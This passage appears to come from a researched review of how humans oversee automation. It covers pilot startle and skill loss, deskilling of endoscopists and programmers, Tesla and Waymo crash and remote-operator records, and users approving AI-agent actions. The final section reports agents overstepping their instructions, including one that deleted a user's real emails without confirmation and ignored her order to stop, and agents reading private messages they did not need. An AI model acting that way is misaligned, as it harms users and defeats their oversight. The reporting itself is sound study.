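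This reasoning fits the accidents, but the experiments above do not test it directly. The autopilot was on in the FAA's scenario, while Landman's pilots were flying by hand when they stalled. To measure the effect of taking over from automation, researchers would have to give pilots the same unexpected failure after a long automated flight and after a long manual one.

### Whether startle explains too much

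In *The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, a poster about their research, Martin, Murray and Bates describe an accident in which the automation cut the thrust to idle. The captain took over but left the thrust at idle for nine seconds, and the aircraft stalled. They write that startle may have contributed. It may have, but the captain might instead have missed the thrust setting or expected the automation to restore thrust.

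Martin and colleagues also think startle may have contributed to a significant number of other accidents in which investigators did not name it as a cause. This claim is open to the criticism that Dekker and Hollnagel made of the concept of complacency. If the only evidence that a pilot was startled is the pilot's poor response, startle does not explain that response.

Startle is easier to identify than complacency because it has physical signs, such as a blink and tightened muscles, that researchers can measure separately from performance. Flight recorders do not capture those signs, so investigators rely on timing. The BEA used timing in the Air France 447 investigation to separate the pilot's first movement of the stick from the error that followed. Timing cannot settle every case, because the stress that follows a startle can outlast it. Researchers also do not know how intense or threatening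 an event has to be to startle a pilot, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023).

Explanations based on frames carry a similar risk. Almost any mistake can look like a failure to reframe once the outcome is known, and Landman had to infer what the West Caribbean captain believed from what he said and did. The experiments support the idea better than the accidents do, because the researchers chose what the pilots would expect before seeing how they responded. Landman's project began in 2015 with a title about inducing startle in flight crews, but during the work she came to see surprise as the larger problem.

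Missing knowledge also explains part of the poor performance. Even when Landman's pilots knew the stall was coming, about half of them failed three of the four standards. She and her colleagues concede that their practice session was too short to make pilots proficient and that full proficiency might protect against surprise. Lack of skill cannot explain why the same pilots did worse in the unexpected stall, but it may have made them easier to disrupt. In Casner's experiment, pilots had difficulty recognising unfamiliar versions because they lacked knowledge, whatever they felt.

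None of these experiments compared good displays with bad ones. A display that is easy to read when a pilot understands the situation may not be when the pilot is still searching for an explanation, so Landman recommends testing new displays on surprised pilots. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019), a separate NASA study, examines the equipment's part in such accidents. An investigator who blames an accident on startle alone may never ask whether the cockpit gave the crew what they needed to work out the problem.

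### How much fear a simulator can produce

Researchers are not allowed to mislead volunteer pilots into thinking they are in danger in a simulator, and must warn them in advance about unpleasant experiences such as startle. They also get few chances to surprise each pilot, because people soon learn to expect an event that has already surprised them.

Simulators produce some stress. Researchers at the University of Otago had pilots fly stalls and engine failures with and without warning. PsyPost reports that heart rates rose after an expected engine failure and more after an unexpected one. But a faster heart rate can reflect effort as well as fear, and the pilots in Landman's stall experiment rated their anxiety at only about 4 out of 10.

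Evidence of how real fear affects pilots comes mostly from their own accounts. When Martin interviewed airline pilots about 45 emergencies and other critical events, they recalled some degree of denial, usually brief, in 15 of them. One described a captain who froze while descending steeply through cloud. The first officer called out the error, tried to take control and hit him, but the captain responded only when they came out of the cloud heading for an apartment building. He turned away just in time. Such memories are uncertain and come only from survivors, but no simulator study could ethically put a pilot in that position.

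Experiments may therefore understate the effects of fear. They may also exaggerate how often pilots fail, because researchers make the events harsher to compensate for the safe setting. The FAA team used its extreme tailwind because pilots would probably have noticed a gentler loss of speed and recovered before the aircraft stalled.

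## Measurements of skill lost through reliance on automation

When Wiener and Curry raised concerns about lost flying skill in 1980, their evidence was little more than the impressions of people who trained pilots. Researchers have since tested pilots, doctors and programmers with the automation switched off. Ideally, a study of how much skill experienced people have lost would test them before and after they came to rely on automation, and compare them with a similar group who never used it. None of the studies of experienced people does all three.

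### Hand-flying and the thinking around it

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, then tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but computers do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether the same pattern holds for them. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. A second pilot sat beside them but offered no advice.

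The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During arrival at the airport, with the autopilot and flight director both off, they went off course on one of 48 assigned legs and strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on seven of 48. Only two had said they practised flying this way even occasionally.

They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons and a paper chart.

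| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot flew the whole procedure without making one of these errors or missing an altitude. Nearly all of them remembered how to work the beacon equipment. They went wrong when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

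The researchers also made some instruments fail and secretly disabled the alerts for those faults. Pilots almost always noticed that something was odd. But when one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 never checked it against the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, as on Air France 447, 15 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, unlike the Air France crew, but half of them set off the warning at least four times before they solved the problem.

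Casner and his colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76), though they were no worse at hand-flying. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along while the computer works. This is plausible, but the sample was small, and a pilot who daydreams in the simulator may make errors that day without having lost any skill. They also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure any decline.

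### Pilots with more and less recent practice

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about hand-flying. They had 126 pilots from a European airline approach Munich in a simulator without an autopilot or flight director. The pilots had to follow two needles, one showing how far they were to the left or right of the ideal path and the other how far above or below it. The airline chose the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer.

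The study compared short-haul with long-haul crews, and captains with first officers. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), which uses the same pilots, reports that the short-haul groups had averaged about 16 landings each in the previous 30 days and the long-haul groups two to four. The short-haul pilots flew more accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

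*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers. Seven captains (26%) strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two first officers (7%). Only nine pilots failed, so the exact ratio between the two failure rates is uncertain.

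Those captains were also about 20 years older than the first officers. The larger experiment deals with this age gap better, because its short-haul captains were older than its long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier. But it couldn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft, because every long-haul pilot flew an Airbus A340 and every short-haul pilot flew a much lighter A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers think pilots can fly both with similar precision, but they acknowledge this limitation.

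Both groups flew highly automated aircraft, although the paper's subtitle gives flight deck automation as the cause of the skill loss. Long-haul pilots get less practice largely because their flights are long and the pilots in a crew share few landings. The experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's claim that manual skill fades without use, but does not show how much of the lack of practice is due to automation.

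The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured every small deviation. Pilots can become measurably less precise and still be good enough to land, and they may not notice the change. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline licence and had overrated their own skills.

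### Doctors who had begun using AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

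Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

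The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were very experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Other things changed besides AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Eligible procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

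The detection rate with AI makes a change in the patients seem more likely. In randomised trials, this kind of AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Yet in the second period the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI's help, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either those patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on. Budzyń and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, and suggest that trials may exaggerate AI's benefits because the doctors in them do worse on days without it.

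Part of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre that started with the highest rate had the largest drop. Similarly, the rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped settle these questions.

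### Replies and a later trial

Some doctors questioned whether a lower detection rate meant that anyone had lost a skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, called the change "skill reallocation", arguing that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths might concentrate on inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same in the Polish study, but they were rare enough that a substantial change could have gone undetected. Van de Sande and colleagues still wanted doctors to practise with the AI off, because somebody has to notice when it is wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

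Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

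| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was reliably better or worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. The other group's result is less informative. Those doctors were still learning, and nearly a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

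Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be real but temporary, which would make it look more like a habit of waiting for the machine to point things out than a loss of skill. Even a temporary decline would matter when a system fails without warning, because the fallback operator, like the Polish doctors, has to work unaided while the habit is still in place and has no weeks to readjust.

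The medical evidence is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish study, with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill after using AI.

### Skills people never acquire

Almost everyone in these studies had learned the job before relying on the automation. All 16 of Casner's pilots said they had practised hand-flying extensively in their early training. The Polish doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants, they already had the skills, so their results may be a poor guide to people who use automation from the start. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer apply if airlines reduce basic training.

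Researchers can study people who are still learning by assigning some to use AI and others to work without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the entire solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

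The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI outscored about three-quarters of the AI group. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for those who worked without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

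The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by having to fix these errors, which fits Bainbridge's view of how operators learn.

Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants had the AI write everything and averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

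Participants took the quiz right after a task of about half an hour, and they did not need to remember Trio for their jobs, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would persist over months of work. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using AI agents that do more of the work, but they did not test this.

Other experiments suggest that the effect on skill depends on whether the learner or the AI does the task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 secondary school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised maths scores by 48% during practice but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without it. In another trial, 968 people practised expressing empathy themselves while an AI only assessed and coached them, and they improved by almost one standard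 deviation.

The training an employer can usefully offer depends on whether an operator lost a skill or never learned it. Someone who once knew how to navigate by beacon may need only a refresher, but someone who never learned would have to be taught from the start. The Air France pilots, for example, had never learned to recover from a stall at high altitude.

### From lost skill to accidents

None of these researchers tracked whether the people they tested later had accidents. A rusty pilot is a danger only if the automation fails in a way that calls for the missing skill, and neither the other pilot nor a second attempt corrects the error. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots have to fly one approach in 10,000 without an autopilot or flight director. If 26% of out-of-practice pilots exceed the limits on those approaches, compared with 7% of well-practised ones, the lack of practice adds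 about two approaches outside the limits in every 100,000 flown. Most of those would probably end safely, since Casner's pilots quickly noticed when they had strayed from the final approach path and went around.

The weaknesses in diagnosis are more worrying, because a pilot who does not know which instrument is wrong may not realise anything needs correcting. But Casner's pilots had no alerts and no help from their colleague, so their error rates are probably higher than those of a full crew in a working cockpit. The harm to the colonoscopy patients would be a cancer that appears years later, and nobody has yet measured whether using AI changes that risk.

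Accident reports cannot provide the missing evidence about skill loss, because investigators rarely know how well a pilot flew by hand years earlier. Airlines could gather better evidence by comparing pilots' scores in regular simulator checks with the errors they make on ordinary flights.

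## Records from normal operation: drivers, pilots and robotaxi supervisors

Records of routine driving and flying can show how often fallback operators catch a fault, but many of the best-known records list only crashes, which makes them much harder to interpret.

### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to a Level 2 car. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, a team led by Ian Reagan of the IIHS had ten volunteers drive a Volvo S90 fitted with instruments that recorded every trip. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. The team counted drivers as disengaged if they were handling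 a phone or other electronics, or had taken their hands off the wheel.

After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control alone, which leaves the steering to the driver, had a weaker effect.

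The change over time is the most useful result. The same ten people became less engaged, so careless drivers choosing to buy automated cars can't explain it. The 12-fold figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often people took their hands off in manual driving. If they did so 0.5% of the time, the figure with Pilot Assist would be about 6%. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so mostly on quiet roads where they felt free to relax anyway.

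Ten volunteers is a small sample, but a follow-up study of three groups of Volvo drivers had a similar result. Reagan says in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology was linked to more distraction in all three. These studies measured what drivers did with their hands and phones, which only roughly indicates whether they would catch a fault. On the Swedish test track, several drivers hit the obstacle even with their hands on the wheel.

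### How long drivers could have seen the hazard

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, started from crashes instead. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was allegedly in use. Investigators excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash.

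In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the crashes to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
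| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. The average takeover in Zhang's analysis of driving experiments took 2.72 seconds. Yet in the 135 incidents where NHTSA could tell what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. Some had probably looked away, but others may have seen the hazard and waited for the car to deal with it, as drivers on the Swedish track did. Vehicle logs record braking and steering, so they can't distinguish between the two. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, but that did not mean they were ready to act.

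In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have taken over the steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's steering but left its cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely, and in 43 the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers' attempts to steer and then switching its steering off. The competing systems NHTSA tested let drivers make a correction and then resumed steering automatically. Autopilot's design therefore gave drivers a reason to avoid small, early corrections.

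Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023, accepting that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency has since stepped up a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which also requires supervision. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before impact.

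The 82% figure covers only crashes, so it doesn't show what share of hazards drivers miss. Drivers who braked in time mostly avoided a crash and so never appeared in the files. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla mostly received data on crashes severe enough to fire an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police report.

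### What pilots catch

Aviation has better records of what operators do right, because airlines put observers in cockpits on normal flights. Observers can record errors that the crew corrects seconds later, which would otherwise leave no trace. A 2013 review by the FAA and the airline industry of flight path management drew on such observations and found that crews routinely corrected faults in the automation and other equipment. An estimate of how much pilots contribute to safety has to include these corrections as well as the accidents pilots fail to prevent.

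Pilots caught 56% of the flight computer errors in the FAA's sample, which, unlike the Tesla files, includes the total number of errors needed to calculate a rate. That rate would be poor if pilots were the only safeguard, but a missed error does not usually cause an accident, since air traffic control, a warning system or a later check may still catch it. The crews had made these errors themselves, and they may be better or worse at catching a machine's mistakes.

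Observers can also record how a crew coped with a problem. Without that record, an airline may credit a safe outcome to a procedure that nobody used, as the authorities did with airspeed failures on flights before Air France 447.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the crashes in reports that a federal order requires companies to send to NHTSA. Fortune (2026) calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven. It compared this rate with Tesla's estimate that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles and NHTSA's estimate that they have a crash every 500,000 miles.

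The comparison is unfair to the robotaxis, which look four to eight times worse than people on these figures. Companies have to report very minor contacts that an ordinary driver might never mention. EVwire, which reproduced all 17 reports up to March 2026, gives an average speed of 5.9 mph (9.5 km/h), and in several of the crashes another road user hit a stationary Tesla. Electrek (2026) found that inattentive human drivers caused most of the crashes.

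The crash count also does not show how many crashes the monitors prevented. To work that out, we would need to know how often the car got into a situation that would have ended in a crash without them. Consider two imaginary fleets that each report 14 crashes:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that would end in a crash without a monitor | 20 | 1,400 |
| Crashes the monitors prevent | 6 | 1,386 |
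| Share prevented | 30% | 99% |
| Crashes reported | 14 | 14 |

Fleet A has good software and poor monitors, while Fleet B has dangerous software and excellent monitors. Removing the monitors would add six crashes in Fleet A and 1,386 in Fleet B, but nobody could tell the two fleets apart using the crash reports.

A log of every intervention would help, but it would include cases where the car would have been fine without the monitor. To identify those cases, engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done next, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

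Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, which allows a rough comparison of crash rates with and without them. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, or about 83,000 miles per crash, which is better than the 57,000 that Fortune calculated for cars with monitors.

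These figures do not show that monitors cause crashes. Tesla presumably removed monitors where it thought the software was ready, and both the software and the cities it served changed during those months. The mileage is also uncertain. On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). For both mileage figures to be right, the driverless fleet must have driven about four times as far in the ten weeks after the call as in the six months before it. By Motorhead's count, the driverless cars had at least six crashes by the end of June, which Tesla apparently did not consider "notable".

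Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a fully autonomous taxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in its first two months of service. That number can't be compared with the other crash figures without knowing the distance driven and the severity of each crash. NHTSA warns that its crash data aren't adjusted for a company's fleet size or mileage.

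### Crashes under remote control

When a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck, a remote operator can drive it. Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions in May 2026, and *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported that remote operators had been driving in two of the crashes. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. By October, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counted five crashes with a remote operator driving among 36 robotaxi crash reports.

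| Date and place | What the remote operator did | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Drove up a kerb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Crashed after taking over to help with navigation | Low |
| May 2026, Houston | Hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Touched a parked SUV while edging past a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Hit a dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

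Lambert correctly writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But a takeover that ends safely does not produce a crash report, so we cannot judge the operators' skill from this. The operators may have freed stuck cars without trouble thousands of times, or only a few dozen times.

The operators also get the hardest cases. Motorhead notes that in four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Bainbridge's complaint that designers leave people whatever they cannot automate fits these operators well, since they had to steer remotely around obstacles that the software had not handled.

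The July 2025 crash is the most revealing because it involved two human backups, a monitor in the car and a remote operator. When the monitor could not get the car to move and asked for help, the remote operator accelerated, turned left and hit the fence. Adding a second person does not help much if the first assumes the second has taken charge. The published description does not show whether that happened here, or whether the monitor had time to stop the car.

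Two other robotaxi companies, Waymo and Zoox, do not have people drive their cars remotely, and Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from them. Waymo's remote staff respond to requests from the car, which drives itself. This avoids the problem of steering from a distance, but the car may have to wait for a response.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go, and it stays stopped until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

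Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They coped for the first few hours, but from about 5 pm the requests far exceeded their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

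The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. The local transport authority, SFCTA, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

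Automated vehicles can cause serious disruption even when their success rate per stop is high. The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

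The city admits that its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it often cannot separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and most were unrelated to automated vehicles.

Waymo had too few remote operators for the number of cars requesting help at once, and nothing suggests that the operators were bored, unskilled or looking away. Suppose ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 20 a minute. That is enough if requests arrive at random through the day, but if 200 cars reach dark traffic signals and send requests within the same minute, the last one waits about ten minutes, and each waiting car may block others behind it. One remote operator can back up many cars only if they do not all need help at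 the same time, and a power cut can make them all need it at once.

Stopping to wait is also a sensible default for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of cars doing so in a city can block ambulances. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operators.

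Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request help. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly rise, so they can respond sooner. The company told city supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and started ranking problems by urgency.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Dropping some of them removes a bottleneck but also a human check. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the operators used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo's accounts of the power cut don't give that figure.

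The changes dealt with dark traffic lights, but the next big disruption came during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock, and the mayor then asked for statewide rules on automated vehicles at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). At the March hearing on the power cut, Waymo had declined to tell city supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, so the city cannot work out how large a surge the company could handle.

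## People asked to approve what AI systems do

Some automated systems propose an action and a person accepts or rejects it. When traffic lights go dark, a Waymo car may wait for a remote operator to confirm that it can cross. Programmers and office workers now approve or reject the actions of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Military officers do the same with targets proposed by software.

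People who approve an AI system's actions don't have to notice when to step in, as someone supervising an automated car does, because the system stops and waits for them. But they still have to know enough to judge the proposal, and a system that is nearly always right gives them little reason to look closely.

### Permission prompts

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an agent's action that could cause harm before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, might show a command that deletes a folder and run it only if the user allows it. A programmer can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

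A careful user would also approve nearly everything, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But a plan leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than a single command.

For an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, except that the testers had to respond to every prompt. They were probably clicking without reading.

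The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. The company also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then has had less practice reviewing commands.

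Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. A user who approves running "setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code is in that script.

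### Approving each step or interrupting

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a February 2026 Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code work without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

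Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who follows the work and stops it when it goes wrong may well protect a project better than someone who clicks "allow" a hundred times. But the figures count interruptions, not mistakes caught, and experienced users may have more occasions to interrupt because they set longer tasks. They may also be tired of prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

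Interrupting an agent also works only if there is time to do it. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so checking the work afterwards is reasonable, but a deleted inbox or a sent payment is harder to reverse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her real emails anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Giving up advance approval of actions like these weakens oversight unless something else blocks them.

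### Experiments on supervising agents

Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. Another group set rules beforehand for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In this group, the seven actions went ahead 60% of the time, mostly because participants approved them when asked.

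Not all of these approvals were mistakes. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 35% let it read private messages it didn't need to see.

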